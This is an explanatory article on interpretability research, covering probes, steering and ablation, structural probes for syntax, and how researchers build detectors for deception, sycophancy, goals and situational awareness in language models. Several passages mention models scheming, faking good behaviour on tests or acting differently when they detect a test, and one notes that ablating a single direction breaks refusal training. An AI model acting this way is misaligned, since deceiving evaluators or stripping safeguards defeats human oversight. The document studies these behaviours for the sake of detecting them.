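# Interpretability without an established taxonomy: how researchers look for goals, values, planning and situational awareness inside AI models

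## What does it mean to look for a concept inside a neural network?

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers write the procedure by which a language model learns, but what it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody chose. Some researchers search these models for information about fairly simple things, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a film review is positive or negative. Others search for goals, values and plans, or for signs that a model has detected facts about its own situation, such as that it is being tested. Researchers looking for goals and values use much the same methods as those looking for grammar, but they have no agreed account of what there is to find.

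### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out what a layer does in the transformer, the standard design. An attention module carries information from one token's position to another, so that the list at the word "it" can take on information about the noun that "it" stands for. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both modules add their results to what is already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the list at any depth is therefore a running sum:

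activation after layer *n* = embedding + everything that the attention modules and MLPs of layers 1 to *n* have added

An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes one token. The model uses the activation after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Any information the model computes about the text can affect that prediction only through the activations, so researchers look there.

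A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 512 marks a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in this space, and a concept may lie along one. This idea owes much to an observation about word embeddings, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces to 2013. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", so the same step through the space turns a masculine word into its feminine counterpart. The running sum is another reason to expect directions, because when one module adds a vector to it, a later module can pick that vector out with a simple weighted sum. Many concepts can also share one activation. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a single activation lies far along the directions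 for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" too.

Researchers call this idea the *linear representation hypothesis*. Its strong form, that every concept a network uses is a direction, has clear counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues stress that a result for one concept in one model does not carry over to others. In two models, for example, researchers found a direction for common pairings such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. Word arithmetic, as in the king and queen example, is also unreliable. One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis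 a "useful approximation", which seems about right.

### A worked example

Suppose a model whose activations have only two numbers, and suppose the concept is cooking. Four texts produce these activations (all the numbers are invented):

| Text | About cooking? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Simmer the sauce until it thickens. | yes | (2, 5) | 5.2 |
| B. She salted the water. | yes | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
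| C. Heat the solution to 80 degrees. | no | (4, 0) | 2.4 |
| D. The train left at noon. | no | (−2, 2) | 0.4 |

One way to get a direction is to subtract the average of the "no" activations from the average of the "yes" activations. The averages are (2.5, 3) and (1, 1), so the difference is (1.5, 2). Dividing by its length, 2.5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. For text A, this gives a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, which measures how far the activation lies along the cooking direction. The last column lists the scores for all four texts.

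Researchers often judge a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In our example, the two cooking texts (A and B) and the two other texts (C and D) make four pairs of a positive and a negative. The direction gives the cooking text the higher score in all four, so the AUROC is 1. If we instead score each text by only the first number of its activation, C's score of 4 is higher than that of either cooking text. Only two of the four pairs are then ranked correctly, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Using only the second number gives 0.75, so neither number separates the two groups perfectly by itself, although the combination does.

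The perfect result deserves some suspicion because the same four texts were used to choose the direction and to test it. A proper study would test it on fresh texts. The laboratory instruction in C also scores only slightly below B. Another recipe-like text from a chemistry manual could score higher than many sentences about food, in which case the direction would track something like "instructions for heating things".

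### Probes, steering and ablation

A direction together with a cut-off score is a simple *probe*: a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. Researchers usually fit one by logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, notes that probes take very little compute to run because the model has already done most of the computation. It also rates the confidence that probes give as low. A standard probe shows only that the activations correlate with the concept, and a model may carry information that it never uses.

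*Steering* tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds the direction to the model's activations and observes how the output changes. Adding three times the cooking direction to text D's activation moves it from (−2, 2) to (−0.2, 4.4) and raises its score from 0.4 to 3.4. If the direction represents cooking, the model should now continue the sentence about the train with something about food.

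*Ablation* instead removes a direction or some other component to see what the model can no longer do. To remove the cooking direction from text A, we subtract 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (−1.12, 0.84) and a score of zero. Shah and colleagues recount that in real chat models, removing one direction was enough to break the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. But Barez and colleagues warn that a model may represent refusal in several places and forms, so the direction an experimenter removes may be only one of them.

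Research on OthelloGPT combines probing and steering. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the rules or a description of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", accuracy never rose above 75%. An earlier team had the same problem, switched to a more complex, non-linear probe, and concluded that the network did not store the board along directions. But when Nanda and colleagues used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", defined relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe reached 99.6%. They then steered the network by adding the "mine" direction for a square held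 by the opponent. The network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

### Why single neurons do not suffice

Concepts often don't have a neuron of their own. A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP, and its output on a given token is a single number. Early work on image models found neurons that matched recognisable things, but it also found one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it represents them as directions that are nearly at right angles, and each neuron contributes to many of them.

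Several researchers challenged that explanation in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that poor tools and fixable flaws in old architectures account for most of the apparent muddle. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in one current language model have one main role. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in another model have a single dominant role, though they acknowledge that some really are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, measured what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled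 cases.

Single neurons may well be easier to interpret than the field believed, but one neuron may not be enough to find a concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who also favour studying neurons, needed about a hundred to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject, as they report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons selected by an AI agent or a simple similarity search were usually worse at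 detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The dispute also depends on what counts as a single concept, which no measurement settles. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one job if the concept is the name, but two if the concept is the person or program it refers to. Tigges and colleagues, like Cammarata, acknowledge that their counts depend on what one treats as a single thing.

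Because of these difficulties, many researchers work with *features*. A feature is one of the parts, often a direction, that researchers get when they decompose a model's activations. It counts as a feature even if no one can say what it means. Usage varies, however, and Barez and colleagues use the word only for structures that correspond to a concept and affect the model's behaviour.

### Representing a concept and being in the state it names

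To write a good continuation of a story about an employee who flatters her manager while copying the company's files, a language model needs some representation of scheming. A probe for scheming may score high on every paragraph of the story, but this doesn't show that the model is scheming, any more than writing the same scene would show that a novelist is. Lee and colleagues list both the Golden Gate Bridge and deception among the concepts for which researchers have found directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Unlike the bridge direction, the deception direction could easily be mistaken for a description of the model itself, because a model could in fact deceive.

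Believing, wanting and intending are *attitudes*, and having one differs from representing the concept of it. Functionalism, a widely held view in philosophy of mind, offers one explanation of the difference. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have beliefs and desires, describes it as the view that a state counts as a belief or desire because of the role it plays in a larger system. On this view, a desire for tea is whatever state leads someone to put the kettle on, given a belief that there is tea in the cupboard. Someone who reads about wanting tea also represents that desire, but the representation doesn't have the same effects.

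The Othello result partly meets this standard, because the model's representation of the board does part of what a belief about the board would do. When Nanda and colleagues altered the represented board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, which gives them a reason to write of changing the model's "belief state".

The same experiment is harder to interpret for scheming. If a researcher adds the scheming direction and the model writes about plots, this shows only that the direction affects the output. The model may have changed only the subject of its prose. The researcher would have to give it a task where scheming was possible and see whether its actions changed, and even then the direction might have prompted it to play a character. A low score on the probe would not rule out scheming either. A model could work steadily against its developers without strongly representing the concept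 "scheming", because observers use that concept to describe the conduct and the model does not need it to act that way.

### Four targets

The distinction matters because safety researchers are concerned about states of the model, not topics in its text. Four such states recur in the literature.

*Planning* means choosing a later step and then picking earlier ones that lead to it. A monitor that could read a model's plans might catch a harmful one before it showed in the output. *Goals* are outcomes that a model works towards in varying circumstances. Researchers want internal evidence of them because, as *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues, a model that was faking good behaviour to gain power would also fake it on behavioural tests. *Situational awareness* is a model's grasp of what it is and what is happening to it. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when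 it isn't being tested. *Values* are the standards by which a model ranks outcomes or conduct. Knowing them would help researchers predict its choices in situations that nobody thought to test.

Each of these methods depends on someone or something deciding what counts as an example of the concept. A probe learns whatever distinction its labels draw, and a steering direction depends on how the texts used to compute it were sorted. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break activations into features without any labels, but a person or another model still has to decide what each feature stands for. In the Othello research, a poor choice of labels lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points and led one team to the wrong conclusion about how the network stored the board. The mistake came to light because anyone could check both sets of labels against the actual board, where every square either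 holds a particular piece or is empty. Researchers have no comparable way to check labels for a model's goals and values.

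## What did linguistics supply for the study of syntax in language models?

Researchers who look for grammar inside a language model can check their labels against earlier work by linguists. Long before such models existed, linguists studying syntax, or how words combine into sentences, had developed competing theories, written rules for applying them, and analysed millions of words of text. Research on syntax in language models therefore gives some idea of what a search inside a model can achieve when the categories already exist.

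### Treebanks

A *treebank* is a collection of sentences in which annotators, following written guidelines, have marked each sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. The best-known English treebank is the Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) describe in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*. Between 1989 and 1992, their team collected over 4.5 million words of American English, including newswire stories and computer manuals. Annotators tagged every word with its part of speech and bracketed the phrases in over half the text.

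A program produced a first analysis, which the annotators then corrected. In an early experiment, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics disagreed on 7.2% of part-of-speech tags when they started from bare text, and on 4.1% when they corrected the program's output. The team also dropped distinctions that people could not draw consistently. Annotators often could not decide whether a phrase was an argument of the verb (such as the thing eaten) or an adjunct (such as the time of the meal), so the team stopped requiring them to choose. Annotators could mark real ambiguity with a special notation. In "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago", for example, "blown ashore" could describe either the boatload or the warriors. The annotator could attach the phrase to the warriors and mark the boatload as another possibility.

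Those percentages concern tags. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured agreement on whole trees. Experienced student annotators analysed 300 Penn Treebank sentences from scratch, and other students reviewed the results. Two independent analyses agreed on 94.2% of attachments (which word each word belongs to), and on 90.3% when the type of relation also had to match. The paper also found that when people correct the output of a parser, a program that assigns trees, their corrected trees are biased towards that output. Two parsers did equally well against trees that people had drawn from scratch, but each beat the other when the reference trees were corrected versions of its own output. The same effect may partly explain why the Penn annotators agreed more when correcting.

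### The structural probe

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. A language model that connects the wrong words will predict the wrong continuation, so learning some syntax can help it predict text. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether models encode entire syntax trees.

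They used dependency trees, in which every word but one hangs from another word, its head. In "the old dog barked", "the" and "old" hang from "dog", and "dog" hangs from "barked". The distance between two words is the number of links, or edges, on the path between them. "The" and "old" stand side by side in the sentence but are two edges apart in the tree, because the path runs through "dog". Apart from the direction of the links, these distances contain the whole tree, since any two words at distance 1 are neighbours. The probe tries to reproduce them as follows:

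1. Run a sentence through the model and record the activation of each word at one layer. Call the activation of word *i* h_i.
2. For each pair of words, compute h_i − h_j and multiply it by a matrix B. This gives a new list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones.
3. Square the new numbers and add them up. The result is the squared distance (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j)).
4. Adjust B to shrink the gap between this squared distance and the number of edges, across all pairs of words in all training sentences:

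   minimise over B: Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over *i*, *j* | edges(*i*, *j*) − squared distance(*i*, *j*) |

   where *n* is the number of words in the sentence.
5. In new sentences, connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance, and count how many of the treebank's edges appear.

Suppose each activation has four numbers, and the model produces (1, 0, 0, 5) for "the", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "old", (0, 0, 0, 2) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1, 6) for "barked". Suppose also that B keeps the first three numbers and discards the fourth, which might hold something unrelated to grammar. The difference between "the" and "old" is (1, −1, 0, 4), whose squared length is 1 + 1 + 0 + 16 = 18. B turns it into (1, −1, 0), whose squared length is 2.

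| Pair | Edges in the tree | Squared distance without B | Squared distance with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the – old | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| the – dog | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| old – dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| the – barked | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| old – barked | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| dog – barked | 1 | 17 | 1 |

The procedure gets all three edges right with B, but only two without it, because it then links "the" to "barked". The match depends on squaring the distances. "The", "old" and "barked" are each one edge from "dog" and two edges from one another. With ordinary distances, "dog" would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs, which is impossible.

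A real probe has a much harder job, because one matrix has to work for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning tried it on BERT and ELMo, two widely used language models of the time, and on several baselines that should not contain syntax:

| What the probe reads | Edges recovered |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| ELMo's word embeddings passed through a random, untrained layer | 59.8% |
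| Averages of ELMo's embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% |
| No activations: link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word embeddings without context | 26.8% |

The most informative comparison is with the untrained layer, which lets the probe combine information from different words but has learned nothing about English. The probe still recovers almost 60% of the edges from it, so training accounts for roughly the last 20 points. The probe also needs few dimensions to recover the syntax. Activations in the larger models have 1,024 numbers, but results did not improve when B produced more than 64 or 128. A second probe, which matched the squared length of Bh_i to a word's depth in the tree, identified the top word of the sentence 90.1% of the time in layer 16 of BERT-large.

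Later tests found weaknesses that these averages hide. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied structural probes to newer models, using specially written sentences. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In very deep trees, the probes did no better than the raw activations. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were, which is evidence against the idea that probes merely pick up familiar word combinations. But the paper also cites a study in which probes failed on sentences made of nonsense words.

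### Control tasks

A probe can score well because the activations encode the property, or because the probe has learned the task by itself from the labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. A *control task* assigns each word a random label from the same set as the real ones and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Run" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it might always count as an adjective. Since these labels contain no grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* measures how much better the probe does on the real task:

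selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy with the real labels and 71.2% with the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one small hidden layer reached 97.3% with the real labels and 92.8% with the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. On finding each word's head, a similar network did slightly better with random labels than with real ones. Cutting the tagging network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

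Selectivity also has a flaw. Activations can contain information about a control task's random labels, because each label depends only on the word and activations carry the word's identity. Control tasks assume this is impossible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a method that prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

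Control tasks also work outside linguistics if researchers can guess which shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will correct the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

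### What the theory contributed

Linguistics gave this research agreed labels, independent annotations, minimal pairs and predictions about structure.

Agreed labels make results comparable. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses the Penn Treebank and its standard training and test sections, but scores each of 42 grammatical relations separately. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) distinguish methods that start from concepts chosen in advance, such as probing, from methods that discover concepts in the activations. Choosing concepts in advance is easy when a discipline has already defined them, but Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a fixed set may miss representations that a model has developed on its own.

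The Penn annotators also finished their work decades before anyone trained BERT, so they could not have adjusted a tree to suit its activations. When a probe recovers most of the edges in their trees, it shows that the model's activations match annotations made independently of them.

*Minimal pairs* are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, which researchers choose so that rival hypotheses predict different results. Suppose a model correctly writes "the key is". It may have learned that verbs agree with their subject, or only that they agree with the nearest noun. "The key to the cabinets" distinguishes these rules, because the second would produce "are". In *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 studies, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) report that the best model matched or beat people in 7 of the 11 categories in BLiMP, a large set of minimal pairs.

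A theory of syntax also predicts how the words in a sentence relate to each other. A tree for a twenty-word sentence predicts 190 distances, one for each pair of words, whereas the label "noun" describes only one word. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the structural probe to the type and direction of each relation, which distances alone do not show.

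Sometimes a theory predicts structure that the probe's training labels leave out. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The labels link the eater to the verb of eating by a single edge in all three. Yet in all 13 models, at most layers, the probe measured a shorter distance for "he ate" than for "him eat", and a longer one for "him to eat". Chen and Chin explain this with phase theory, a part of Chomskyan grammar that divides sentences into units which close off once complete. Word order alone could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. The explanation is less firm than the pattern. Phase theory predicts one effect that lengthens the distance in "he ate" and another that shortens it, and does not clearly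 fix in advance which is stronger. When Chen and Chin swapped in the activation of a different main verb, the distances changed as they had predicted in only 8 of the 13 models.

None of this establishes that a model uses the syntax it encodes. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervened on the model. Chen and Chin cite a comparison of 32 models in which structural-probe accuracy did not predict performance on minimal pairs.

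### Linguists disagree too

The labels in a treebank are less settled than they look, because a sentence can have more than one reasonable analysis. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two sets of rules for drawing dependency trees. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, so in "chased the cat from the room", "room" depends on "chased" and "from" depends on "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more weight to function words, so "from" depends on "chased" and "room" depends on "from".

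Kulmizev and colleagues trained structural probes on UD and SUD trees in 13 languages. In BERT, the probes recovered UD trees more accurately than SUD trees, by 3 percentage points at layer 7 and by 4 when they could combine all layers. The gap exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese at some layers. At other layers, the probes recovered SUD trees better for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

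UD's advantage in most languages may reflect what the probe can recover more than how BERT represents syntax. UD trees are flatter than SUD trees, with an average height of 4.2 edges against 5.9, and the languages with the largest difference in height tended to show the largest advantage for UD (a correlation of 0.82). This fits Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that structural probes struggle with deep trees. Ordinary parsers built on BERT learned the two formalisms about equally well, so SUD is not simply harder to learn.

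Researchers could still study this disagreement because both camps had written down their rules and applied them to the same sentences. This let Kulmizev and colleagues measure how much the choice of rules mattered.

### What exists for goals, values, situational awareness and planning

| | Agreed labels | Annotations independent of the model | Minimal pairs | Predicted structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
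| Planning | in part | in part | yes, for simple tasks | in part |
| Situational awareness | in part | for the situation only | in part | missing |
| Values | in part, from psychology | for texts only | in part | in part, for people |
| Goals | missing | only for goals trained in on purpose | in part | in part |

Independent annotations are the hardest to replace. An annotator can draw a sentence's syntax tree without knowing anything about the model that will process the sentence, but can't identify a model's goals from text alone, because those goals belong to the model. Labeling the characters in novels who want revenge would at best help researchers train a probe for the concept of wanting revenge, not for the model's own goals.

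Of goals, values, planning and situational awareness, planning is the most like syntax, because researchers can compare a model's activations with what it eventually writes. If it solves a puzzle in five steps, they can test whether its activations before the first step already encode the fifth. A successful probe would not prove that the model planned, because the fifth step may be predictable from the puzzle alone. Minimal pairs can help, such as two puzzles that allow the same first moves and differ only in the required ending. A model that plans should begin them differently. Computer scientists have also long described plans as ordered steps with subgoals, though a language model's plans need not take that form.

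For situational awareness, researchers often know the facts that the model might detect. They can label a prompt as a test because they wrote it, and they can write a second version without the clue that reveals the test. But the label describes the situation, which the model may not have noticed. Researchers also have no theory of how the parts of situational awareness fit together, such as whether a model that represents being tested must also represent who is testing it.

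Psychology already has a classification of values. Schwartz's theory also predicts which values conflict, but it describes people, and a model's values may fall into different categories. Dilemmas that set one value against another can serve as minimal pairs, although changing a dilemma usually changes more than the values in conflict.

Formal definitions of goal-directedness specify when a system counts as pursuing a goal, but they don't list which goals to look for. Researchers can put a model in a situation where two possible goals call for different actions, but they have to suspect those goals already. They can also deliberately train a goal (a *planted objective*) into a model and see whether a method finds it. They then know the right answer, but a goal that a model acquires by accident may look quite different inside.

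## How is a probe built when the researcher has to invent the labels?

Researchers have no equivalent of a treebank that marks which of a model's replies are deceptive, so they write the examples for a deception probe themselves or have a language model write them. The practice comes from research on images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) proposed that an analyst interested in a concept such as stripes collect photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, then train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart.

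### The usual procedure

Most recent work on language models uses *contrast pairs*, inputs written to differ only in the target concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes for three concepts in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, they followed a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research:

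1. Write the pairs. Bajwa and Poesio wrote two versions of a short conversation around each of 306 true facts. One version tells the assistant that it is honest, the other that it is deceptive. In both, the assistant begins the same reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which stops five words early so that it could still end truthfully or falsely.
2. Record the activations. They used only those at the words of the reply, because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would give the answer away.
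3. Compute a direction. They used both logistic regression and the method of the cooking example, the *difference of means*: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, here the deceptive average minus the honest one. With pairs, any part of the activation that is the same in both members cancels out.
4. Choose a layer. They fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers on part of the training pairs and scored it on the rest. Layer 12 did best for deception.
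5. Test the probe on held-out texts, preferably ones that someone built in a different way.

Three of their five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1 on facts not used in training. On a second set, made up of scenarios where only the instructions differ, as in training, the best probe reached 0.992. On a third set, where the instructions are the same and the answers differ, no probe exceeded 0.706. Model size may explain part of this drop, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 on the same set with a 70-billion-parameter model.

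In a steering test on the third set, adding twice the difference of means to the model's activations on an honest transcript moved its verdict on whether the assistant was deceptive about a third of the way towards its verdict on deceptive transcripts. But when the model wrote its own replies under steering, their deceptiveness scores changed by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. The direction may have more to do with recognising deception than with deceiving, although the scores for the replies came from a single AI judge that nobody had checked against human ratings.

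### Where the definition enters

A researcher can follow these steps without defining deception, but their choices implicitly define it. The wording of the pairs matters most. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens the probes read. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the other three factors explained at most 2.7% each. In a larger Llama model, the instructions explained 71.0%.

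Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and forgery, based on an existing classification of human deception. On a dataset in which models come under pressure to contradict facts they know, the probe built with generic instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while the one built with instructions about lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697. They conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive, and that different intents need different probes. The results also fit a more modest reading, in which "deception" covers several distinctions and the wording of the instructions determines which one the probe detects. A probe's name doesn't reliably indicate which distinction that is. When the team generated test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only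 eight.

Sometimes the researcher supplies only the name of a character trait and a short description, and a language model writes the pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which are built this way, and its example description for sycophancy is "excessive agreeableness and flattery". In the data that Bajwa and Poesio used, a reply is sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. A reply that flatters the user and then corrects the mistake would be sycophantic only by the first definition, yet researchers would call both directions "sycophancy".

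The choice of negative examples can change the concept just as much. Of the non-sycophantic replies that Bajwa and Poesio trained on, 29% agree with a user who is right. Without these, a probe could succeed by detecting any agreement. Even with them, a probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of negatives that disagree and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. Their best probe scored 0.976 on familiar topics, clearly above that, but only 0.879 on arithmetic. They acknowledge not testing whether the probes separate sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

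Finally, someone has to label the test set. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training texts and rated the stakes of both training and test texts from 1 to 10. The team discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and those on which GPT-4o reported low confidence. On a sample, the remaining labels agreed well with the team's own, and the best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the data used for development. That figure measures agreement with GPT-4o on cases it confidently rated high or low, but a monitor in actual use would also encounter less clear cases.

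### Why accuracy cannot identify the concept

A probe can score well on a concept without having seen a single example of it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe to detect a concept, such as horses, and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the concept itself, against 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The second probes must have relied on things that tend to accompany the object. The two probes' directions for each concept were also fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), though some similarity was bound to result from choosing pictures that the ordinary probe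 had scored highly.

Two accurate probes for the same concept can also differ. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared directions for the same 32 concepts learned from two collections of images. Both sets of directions predicted the concepts well, but the two directions for each concept were not very similar.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line argument for why accuracy cannot settle the matter. Let T be the target concept and N a *nuisance attribute*, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it in the data. In a restaurant review, T might be 1 if the writer praises the service and 0 if not, and N might be the same for the food. Compare a score that equals T with one that equals T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the possible scores are:

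| Service praised (T) | Food praised (N) | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under T + αN, every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most α, which is less than 1. T and T + αN therefore both have an AUROC of 1, but if the writer's opinion of the food changes and nothing else does, only T + αN changes. Control tasks would not reveal the mixture, because they detect probes that memorise individual words, and praise for food is a real property of the text.

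### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein built 70 *extractors* (ways of turning an activation into a score) by applying difference of means, logistic regression and a related method at seven depths. In the main experiment, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts.

Klein then measured how much the scores changed after edits meant to change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had rewritten what the restaurant reviews said about the food. A language model swapped the gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses, and reworded product reviews to add or remove negations ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer. Two AI judges filtered the edits, rejecting 59% of those to restaurant reviews but only 7% of those to biographies. *Nuisance sensitivity* is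 the average change in score divided by the average score gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and 1 means they shift the score as much as a change in the target would. For the score T + 0.6N, it is 0.6.

The table gives the range of sensitivity among extractors whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's, to within 0.01:

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
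|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | .54–.83 | .25–.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | .09–.42 | .11–.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | .03–.12 | .02–.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | .11–.22 | .06–.25 |

In the most extreme case, changing only the comments on the food moved the "service" score more than four-fifths of the way to the opposite verdict. Replacing neutral words with synonyms barely changed the scores. A researcher could not have found the less sensitive extractors by looking for slightly higher accuracy, because AUROC correlated positively with sensitivity in some settings and negatively in others.

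The training data caused most of the problem. Writers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative product reviews, but Klein had selected training reviews in which the first person went with negative opinions. As a result, the scores depended more on the first person than on negation, which actually is more common in negative reviews.

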